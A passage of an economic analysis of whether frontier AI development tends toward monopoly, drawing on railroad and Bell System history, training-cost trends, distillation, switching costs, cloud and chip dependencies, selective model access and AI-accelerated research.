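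Even the consolidated railroads kept only part of the value they created. Kshirsagar attributes this partly to their charging by weight and distance rather than taking a share of the cargo's value. When access to distant markets made it worthwhile for farmers to specialise or buy machinery, the farmers kept the gains. This is broadly right but oversimplifies railroad pricing. Railroads sorted freight into classes and charged more per ton for silk than for coal, partly because silk merchants could afford it. But they could not easily charge two farmers different rates for the same wheat because one farm was more profitable.

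AI developers mostly charge by the token, a short piece of text, which is much like charging by weight. A hedge fund and a student who use the same model pay the same published price per token, however much money they make from the answers. Kshirsagar still expects AI companies to keep more of the value than railroads did. The better reason to expect this is that nobody caps the price of a token, whereas after 1906 a commission could cap a railroad's rates.

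Railroad track also lasts far longer than AI chips. Track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, so farmers could benefit from it long after the original investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years and concludes that a crash would leave little for newcomers to buy cheaply. Only the companies with enough cash to keep replacing their chips (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) would survive.

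Short-lived equipment can also help newcomers. A railroad that had already paid for its track could undercut a newcomer for decades. An AI developer has to replace its chips every few years and its models even sooner, so a well-funded newcomer starts less far behind. The need for frequent replacement therefore protects the leader much more from poorly funded rivals than from well-funded ones.

### The case for an AI monopoly

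Before ChatGPT's release, Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI systems might be natural monopolies. Narechania pointed out that developing and training a system costs a lot while answering each extra query costs little, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. The argument is strongest where development is especially expensive and network effects also favour the largest supplier. But Narechania conceded that writing software was cheap compared with building a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating it wasted less.

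Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to particular uses. They added that the cost of data makes entry more expensive for latecomers. Early developers collected much of their text from the internet for free, but sites such as Reddit have since begun to restrict access or charge for it. They thought that some fields, and perhaps many, had room for only one or a few foundation models.

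In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that people rated above the original GPT-4, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledged in a revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had reached third place in the rankings within 17 months.

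The revised paper kept the underlying argument that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as spending on computing for frontier models grows. That spending had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, and Korinek and Vipra noted that if the trend simply continued, a model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. They thought rising costs had already helped push three start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, into deals with larger companies. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

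The market is growing too, and the economists didn't know whether it would grow faster than the cost of staying in it. So far it has, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. The trend is for training costs to triple each year. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Costs that triple in a year rise by about 32% a quarter, so another slowdown like that would leave revenue growing more slowly than the trend in training costs.

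### Training budgets beside revenue

Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with what it earns. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and they put the cost of running ChatGPT at perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They argue that if $6 billion of spending can bring in over $10 billion, fixed costs are not keeping other companies out.

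Their argument still holds in 2026 for a single training run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If costs have roughly tripled each year since, a similar frontier run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. That is as much as a large power station costs, which weakens Narechania's old concession. But it is less than 6% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

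Staying at the frontier costs more than a single training run, because developers also pay for failed runs, small experiments and research on models they never release. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI interprets the training figure as covering all research computing, and estimates that serving customers cost another $2.7 billion. On this wider measure, Anthropic's fixed cost was 91% of its revenue and exceeded the cost of inference.

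Research probably took a smaller share of revenue in 2026, because revenue grew so much. Anthropic spent at least $17 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months. If 60% of that went to research, as in 2025, research cost at least $10 billion, or nearly a third of revenue. The 60% is a guess, but even half of that $10 billion would be far more than the cost of one training run.

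These figures suggest a concentrated market with a few leaders rather than a single survivor. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. If staying at the frontier costs $14 billion a year in research computing, the formula √(S/F) implies room for between two and three developers. Counting the AI sales of Google and others would raise the number somewhat. The formula is crude, and investors can cover the losses of more companies than that for years.

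The answer also depends on how firms compete. The formula assumes that competition leaves firms some profit. If firms sell identical products and compete only on price, as railroads did in a rate war, the price falls to the cost of inference and no firm recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought that AI was close to this condition in 2024. Fierce price competition can therefore benefit customers at first but leave fewer companies in the market.

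Differences between products make it less likely that one developer will serve the whole market. Goldstein and Salib observe that ChatGPT may solve a mathematics problem that Claude cannot, while Claude may write better computer code, and that some customers will pay for both. The more customers' preferences differ, the more developers can survive. But a developer can also charge more when its customers strongly prefer its model, so variety is more likely to prevent a monopoly than to prevent high prices.

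### What it costs to catch up

A fast follower can compete with the leading company by matching its product some months later at a much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib believe that such firms can keep undercutting the leaders indefinitely, because better methods steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance. They cite an estimate that this cost halves about every eight months. They write that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, the railroads would not have been an especially harmful natural monopoly.

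At that rate, however, a follower that waited six months would still have to spend about $590 million to match a model that cost $1 billion. It would have to wait eight months to halve the price, and more than two years to cut it to a tenth. Goldstein and Salib's own halving time therefore implies only a modest discount, although they describe training a model that matches the best one of six months earlier as cheap.

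Training frontier models is also getting more expensive, while matching older performance is getting cheaper. If frontier costs double every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly trend, a follower eight months behind pays half of what the leader paid for the same performance and a quarter of what the leader is paying now. But the follower's next model will cost twice as much as its last. Matching a $3.8 billion training run eight months later would cost about $1.9 billion, which a large technology company can easily afford but most start-ups cannot. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

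DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a much lower training cost than the eight-month rule predicts. It put the cost of training its V3 model in late 2024 at just over $5 million, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Under the rule, the 21 months between the two releases should have cut the cost to about a sixth, or $16 million. V3 was also the better model. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that OpenAI had such costs too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods without repeating the research. That seems right, and it explains why followers can develop models more cheaply than the leader, which has to pay to find out what works.

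Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it, also give followers an advantage. In a 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing therefore has an error only about 12% higher.

Whether customers would notice a 12% difference depends on the task. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the follower's model 98%. On a single question, they are almost equally useful. On a task with 100 steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the leader's model succeeds 37% of the time and the follower's 13%. As customers hand longer tasks to AI agents, a small lead in accuracy could become worth much more. The argument from scaling laws is weakest here, because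 it assumes that models with nearly equal performance are nearly equal in value.

### Counting the competitors

According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active models that take in and produce text rose from 22 to 453.

A count of this kind is a poor measure of competition at the top, since the smallest developers may sell only to customers who want something cheap. The OECD also tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight over three years, and most models held that position for only a few months. Even eight overstates the number of rivals the leaders face, because a company can qualify with a mediocre model at a very low price. Goldstein and Salib estimate that roughly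 four companies produce the most capable models. Sutton's theory would predict this pattern of a few leaders and dozens of smaller firms.

The leaders have changed, however, which is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly that favours whoever starts first. In 2017, Google had plenty of money and computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. As Goldstein and Salib point out, OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. By November 2024, the leading developers' models were also close in quality. Using a ranking based on users' votes, Korinek and Vipra calculated that the top developer's best model would beat the fourth developer's best model only 58% of the time. Entering the market was still expensive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on investment from large technology companies.

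Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half, leaving the rest for others. But OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the rest of the world, so the capacity available to others may not keep up.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models limit how long a leader can charge monopoly prices. Several cloud companies can offer the same open-weight model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best of these models match what frontier models could do about six months earlier.

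Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. The company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Both companies could also buy models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their choices show that a cheaper follower can win business in the leaders' home market.

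Free models depend on someone being willing to pay for their development. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and that doing so was its only way to become relevant in a market it had entered late. Even so, its licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. A developer that catches up with the leaders may decide that its next model is too valuable to give away.

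Followers can shorten the gap through distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers to many questions and train their own model to produce similar ones. This saves them much of the work of writing good examples and finding out which methods produce them. It also helps explain how followers can catch up sooner than falling training costs alone would allow.

The leading developers try to prevent distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and developers can block suspicious accounts or hide the reasoning a model produces before answering. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a legitimate busy customer might have, so distillation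 is hard to detect by examining accounts individually.

A developer could stop most distillation by not selling access to its best model. It would give up the revenue, but rivals could learn only from its weaker models, so the six-month lag would probably grow.

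## Whether users and suppliers get locked to the leader

A few developers can afford to train advanced models, but a rival's cheaper or better model lowers prices only if customers can switch to it. Four mechanisms can tie customers to one firm: network effects, data feedback, switching costs and control of a bottleneck.

### How a market tips

A product has a direct network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. With data feedback, a firm learns from its users' behaviour, improves the product and so attracts more users, even if those users never interact. Switching costs are the money, time and records that a customer loses by changing supplier. They help both small and large firms retain customers, so on their own they tend to keep market shares stable. A firm controls a bottleneck when its rivals need something it owns, such as the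 only wire into each home, and can't readily replace it.

Network effects and data feedback can make a market tip, where one firm's small lead grows until it has nearly all the customers. Suppose a town has two telephone networks that don't connect, one with 6,000 customers and the other with 4,000. If being able to call one more person is worth a cent a month, the larger network is worth $60 a month to a customer and the smaller one $40. At equal prices, people choose the larger network, and each person who joins widens the gap. Once the split is 8,000 to 2,000, the networks are worth $80 and $20. If the larger company then charges $30 a month, the smaller one would have to pay customers $30 a month to match its offer.

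Using several suppliers at once, which economists call multihoming, stops this process. In the earlier example, if 5,000 of the larger network's 6,000 customers and 3,000 of the smaller one's 4,000 also rent a telephone from the other company, both networks reach 9,000 people and a newcomer has no reason to prefer the larger one. But 8,000 people then pay two bills. Connecting the networks would bring the same benefit without the second bill, which is why a leading firm often resists it.

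### The Bell System

Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and independent companies entered the market, many of them in towns that Bell's companies had ignored. A little over ten years later, according to the history *The Competitive Years*, the independents had more than 2,000,000 customers, while the Bell System, made up of AT&T and the local companies it controlled, had 1,278,000. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* gives Bell about half of the country's telephones in 1907, so on either count Bell's head start had not let it dominate the market.

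In some cities, two telephone networks competed for the same customers and refused to connect with each other. Milton Mueller's dissertation *The Telephone War* looks for the origins of the American telephone monopoly in this competition. Cybertelecom's *AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment and the end of telephone competition* (2017) describes how businesses sometimes kept several telephones on a desk to reach customers on different networks. This practice, known as multihoming, helped the smaller networks survive.

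Long-distance lines were harder to duplicate. AT&T owned the best of them and refused to let independent companies connect to them, as Satkowiak recounts in the trade publication Cablefax. An independent company's customers could call their neighbours but often could not call a distant city. AT&T was also buying up independents and had taken control of Western Union, the leading telegraph company, and the federal government sued.

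AT&T settled by letter on 19 December 1913, when its vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised to sell the Western Union shares, connect independent companies to the long-distance network and limit purchases of other telephone companies. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, describes the last promise as an end to acquisitions, while the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* describes it as a duty to sell as many lines as AT&T bought. AT&T did neither, buying about 325,000 telephone stations between 1914 and 1918 and selling about 155,000, according to History of Computer Communications.

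The promise to connect covered only long-distance calls, so customers of rival networks in the same town still couldn't call each other. It also gave independents less reason to build a long-distance network of their own. In 1921, Congress let telephone companies merge with regulators' approval, and over the next 13 years the Interstate Commerce Commission approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. By 1939, Bell had 83% of American telephones and 98% of the long-distance wire.

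Bell was by then a regulated monopoly, with state commissions and the FCC controlling its rates. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made most of the equipment that its local companies bought. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from Bell, but the 1956 settlement let Bell keep it and required Bell to license all its existing patents without charging royalties.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of free licensing by comparing later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. Free licensing increased inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly through young and small companies. The published article (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. The likely reason is that a computer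 company could use Bell's electronics patents and sell to anyone, whereas a maker of telephone exchanges still had as its main potential customer Bell, which bought from itself.

The same problem returned in long distance. In the 1970s, a newcomer called MCI sent calls between cities by microwave radio, but it needed Bell's local wires to reach most customers and accused Bell of obstructing it. The government sued again in 1974. AT&T was then, by many standards, the largest company in the world, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*. It agreed in January 1982 to split up, and did so on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept long distance and manufacturing. The regional companies had no long-distance business to favour, and the settlement required them to give every carrier equal access.

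*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19% after the breakup. Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before, despite widespread fears for Bell Labs, the group's celebrated research division. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but prices and market shares also changed. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in the mid-1990s.

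Bell pulled ahead of the independent telephone companies by buying them and by controlling lines they needed. Its network effect had not been enough to defeat them. Bell then kept its position for some seventy years, until the government broke it up.

### Search, social media and online retail

Digital platforms tipped much faster. Korinek and Vipra describe a pattern in which rivals rushed in after a first mover and lost money for years, until most gave up and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that competition officials have since admitted their agencies missed or underestimated this process.

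| Market | Leader | Position | Company's profit in 2024 | Profit as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Google | About 90% of American searches | $100 billion | 0.34% |
| Social media | Meta | Over 3 billion daily users | $62 billion | 0.21% |
| Online retail | Amazon | About 40% of American online sales | $59 billion | 0.20% |

The profits cover each company's whole business, and Amazon earned more than half of its operating profit from cloud computing. Even with their other businesses included, all three companies fall below the old corporate record of 0.54%, so they became extremely profitable when a large market tipped toward them but did not break the record.

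People who search the web gain nothing directly from other searchers. Google overtook Yahoo and AltaVista with better results, then learned from what users clicked. In 2021 it paid about $26 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, under agreements a court later found unlawful. Microsoft spent heavily on a similar product, Bing, but won only about 6% of American searches.

Social media has the strongest network effects of the three, yet Facebook still displaced Myspace as the leader. News Corporation bought Myspace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook had started by expanding from campus to campus, and students cared more about having classmates on a network than about its total size. TikTok later attracted users by showing them videos from strangers, so they didn't need friends there. Joining was also free, so people could try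 it without leaving Facebook or Instagram. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021.

In online retail, buyers and sellers attract each other. Amazon added fast delivery and a paid membership, which encourage people to shop there first. But shoppers can check another website in seconds and merchants can list on several, which helps explain why Amazon's share of online retail is much smaller than Google's share of search. Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, entered the United States in 2022 with very low prices and heavy advertising. Successful challengers such as TikTok and Temu offered something the leader did not, while Bing mostly offered the same thing as Google.

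### What AI developers learn from their users

Korinek and Vipra point out that a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins. So far, chatbots therefore lack the network effect that mattered most for the telephone and Facebook. Network effects could grow if chatbots became platforms for other companies' products. OpenAI began allowing custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and within months people had made more than 100,000, some of which linked to outside services.

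Data feedback is harder to judge. Korinek and Vipra think it matters significantly, because developers can train on users' conversations, but they don't think this data is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data feedback can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough.

The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which cover data as well as computing, give a rough idea of how quickly the value of additional data falls. Error shrinks roughly in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training data. If a leader has 100 million useful conversations and a follower has 10 million, another 10 million would cut the leader's error by about 1% and the follower's by about 6%. If the leader instead keeps collecting ten times as much as the follower, both errors fall by the same percentage, and the leader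 stays ahead but its relative advantage doesn't grow. The formula describes ordinary text rather than conversations, so it only illustrates Gans's argument.

Developers also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Software can check many mathematical answers and computer programs, so a developer can produce more training data this way by adding computing power, without needing more customers. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that self-play and synthetic (model-generated) data were already replacing collected data. They cited an estimate that about 70% of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic.

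Real customers supply information that is hard to simulate. A company whose agents handle long tasks in thousands of offices can see where the agents fail and whether employees accept the results. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, which limits this advantage. *Contested Ground* (2025), a report from the consultancy Charles River Associates, concludes that the powerful data feedback seen in search and social media seems largely absent from generative AI. This conclusion seems right for conversations but less certain for agents.

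A leading AI firm may gain an advantage from data collected in its other businesses. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that large technology firms benefit from combining data across several markets rather than from any single dataset. Google, for example, can train on YouTube videos, whereas 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data collection, according to a finding cited by Korinek and Vipra. In a theoretical model from *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), better AI helps data-rich firms most, but access to processed data lets firms with weaker AI compete. That access depends partly on whether firms can buy data from one another, which *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) treats as a key factor in whether market power lasts.

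### How often customers leave

Switching costs probably do more to lock in AI customers. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects and preferences is more useful than an equally capable one that has yet to learn them. A personal agent may also have access to the user's email, calendar and payment accounts, and its replacement would need the same permissions and trust.

Businesses face a similar problem with the software they build around a model. They write instructions for the model, test it for mistakes and connect it to internal databases. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the consultancy Fideres, suggests that this software could lock customers in more firmly than the model itself, since the best models overtake each other every few months. The OECD says that security concerns could raise switching costs as AI agents become part of companies' computer systems.

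Suppose moving to a rival's model costs a company $60,000 in engineers' time and saves it $5,000 a month. The move pays for itself after a year. If the company expects its current supplier to catch up within six months, it will stay and keep paying the extra $5,000 a month. Rapid changes in which developer leads can therefore make customers less willing to switch. But a new customer may stay for years, so developers have a reason to offer discounts at the start, which give the customer some of the later profit in advance.

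AI can also lower switching costs. A coding agent can rewrite the code that connects a company's software to the AI model it uses, and a user can ask one chatbot to write out what it remembers and give the result to another. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) predicts that AI tools will help people compare and change suppliers in other markets too, but warns that agents tied to a large cloud company's products could increase dependence on that company.

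Default placement favours firms that already have an audience. Google and Microsoft have built AI into Gmail and Office, so an employee can use these assistants without looking for another. Flat subscription fees also discourage people from using more than one provider. A second $20 subscription costs $20 a month even if a person hardly uses it, while a business that pays by the token can send a rival provider a single task for a few cents.

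The best usage data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in usage there at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

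Demirer and colleagues found less movement on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. The measure also counts models rather than developers, and OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm using two versions of GPT would count toward the 50%, while one using GPT on Azure and Claude elsewhere might not. The figure is weak evidence that businesses use models from several developers, although *Contested Ground* also reports that they do.

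Customers who upgrade often stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its predecessor lost almost as much usage on OpenRouter as the new model gained, and other developers' models lost very little. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but had only a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025. Customers may have been paying for qualities that the tests didn't measure, or they may have preferred a supplier they knew.

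Habit and tooling have not protected the revenue of OpenAI, the original leader. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, had another 30%, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in far more than OpenAI. The two companies' accounting differs, but OpenAI clearly no longer dominates. It has done better at keeping consumers, who are more likely to rely on a single chatbot.

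### Chips, clouds and cross-investments

A developer can also get locked in to its suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD. Nvidia has 98% of the market for graphics processing units in data centres, by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, and its profits there are already larger than any developer's revenue. The large cloud companies also design chips, build AI models and sell software that uses them. This vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of production, can lower prices because customers no longer pay a separate markup at each stage. But it also gives a supplier a reason to refuse rivals an input or sell it on worse terms, which economists call foreclosure.

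Investment can create similar ties without a merger. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by 2024 and was for a time its exclusive cloud provider. The Federal Trade Commission found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic were effectively tied to spending on the investors' clouds, according to Jing, who worked on the commission's investigation. A smaller cloud company might offer better service and still lose the business because it can't provide billions in capital.

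The ties between AI developers and cloud companies have loosened as the developers have grown. OpenAI threatened antitrust action over its spending requirements and has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon. Anthropic sells its models through all three large clouds, so none of them alone controls its access to customers. This multihoming by a supplier limits what each cloud company can demand.

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI while supplying chips to their competitors. Because demand for the best chips exceeds supply, Nvidia could help the companies it partly owns by serving them first. Jing acknowledges that there is no public evidence of this, but argues that Nvidia's duty to shareholders would require it. That claim is too strong, because Nvidia also benefits from having many competing customers. A few dominant developers could bargain for lower prices or design their own chips.

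Developers can end up depending on direct competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy $45 billion of computing power from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Jing worries that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's plans or raise prices at a critical moment. SpaceX might also compete less hard against a company that pays it so much.

Model developers can in turn put pressure on their own customers. A company that builds a coding tool on Claude depends on Anthropic for the model while competing with Anthropic's Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that a model developer could give its own product better access, and that American antitrust law probably wouldn't stop it. Ordinary product launches can also favour some customers. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before their competitors.

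### Claude Mythos and selective access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the first organisations to receive it, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model to protect their own systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

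Singh argues in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, that this gave powerful companies an unfair head start. Google could repair its browser before smaller competitors had a chance to examine theirs. CrowdStrike, a large security company, had the model while smaller security companies did not. Singh also notes that OpenAI once called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, but no large-scale harm followed its release. The case for caution was stronger this time, because Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

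Banks outside the programme were worried. Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. European banks feared that American firms would have better defences. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission offering help, Payment Expert (2026) reports. OpenAI also gave more financial institutions access to GPT-5.5, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos*. Banks that Anthropic had turned away therefore had an alternative, whether or not it was as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

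Anthropic did not have complete control over access either. In June, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, the next version. Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval.

By November, the restriction affected far fewer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Mythos's price had also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for the April preview to $8.

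Selective access gives a developer economic power even at low prices, because the developer decides who gets the best tools first and on what conditions. The extent of that power depends on how long rivals take to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A developer with a lead of several years could decide which banks, hospitals and software companies stayed in business by choosing which of them got the strongest systems.

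## Whether a lead in AI research feeds itself

A lead of several years would be worth far more to a developer than one of six months, and AI offers an unusual way to lengthen a short lead because models can help researchers build the next models. In what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, a developer with better models does research faster, so it gets still better models sooner and its rivals fall further behind. The mathematician I. J. Good described the limiting case in a 1965 essay. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

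Railroads, power stations and telephones had no such loop. A locomotive could haul rails for the next line, and income from Insull's turbines paid for larger ones, but neither helped an engineer invent anything. The closest parallel is probably the machine-tool trade of nineteenth-century Britain, where workshops used accurate lathes to build more accurate ones. Henry Maudslay's London workshop led the trade early in the century but never became a monopoly. Toolmakers sold their machines to anyone who could pay, and Maudslay's employees, including Joseph Whitworth and James Nasmyth, left to start their own firms. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep its best model to itself, and that model may help invent the next one as well as build it.

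In a more familiar loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, to a pace that would amount to less than fivefold over a year.

### When a lead widens

Let one point of capability be the progress a developer made in a month before AI began to help, and let v be its research speed in points a month. AI's help raises v as models improve, but research also gets harder, which lowers it. A developer therefore speeds up only if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Each month the follower also picks up some fraction, λ, of the gap G from published papers, former employees of the leader and the leader's own products. The monthly change in the gap is

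v(leader) − v(follower) − λG

and the gap widens only while this is positive.

Suppose the leader has 30 points and the follower has 24. At the old speed of one point a month, the follower is six months behind. The table shows their positions a year later if nothing leaks. The lead in months is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score.

| Research speed over the year | Leader | Follower | Lead in points | Lead in months |
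|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 1 point a month | 42 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader doubles now, follower doubles on reaching 30 points | 54 | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| Leader doubles now, follower never does | 54 | 36 | 18 | 9 |

If the follower gets the same help once it reaches the same level, it reaches each later level six months after the leader, however fast the leader advances. Doubling the pace therefore doubles the lead in capability but leaves it at six months. A developer can charge far above cost only for work that rivals' systems can't do. At the doubled pace there is twice as much of that work, but the leader still has each piece of it to itself for only six months. The lead grows in months only if something stops the follower from speeding up in the same way.

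Leaks shrink the lead on either measure. When the leader advances two points a month, the follower advances one on its own, and the gap is six points, the follower keeps pace if leaks let it close a sixth of the gap each month. If they let it close only a tenth, the gap grows until it levels off at ten points.

### How much of the research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, estimates how often the company's own agents finish a researcher's task without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

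Better agents are only one possible reason for the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have learned what to delegate. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. But the trade was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

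Agents have mostly carried out ideas rather than supplied them. An earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This may be changing. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

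Automating part of a job can speed up the whole job only so much. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and agents make that half ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55% as long, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's growing output of code. The limit rises as agents take over more kinds of work, and it disappears only when they can do all of it.

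METR also tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI's help alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

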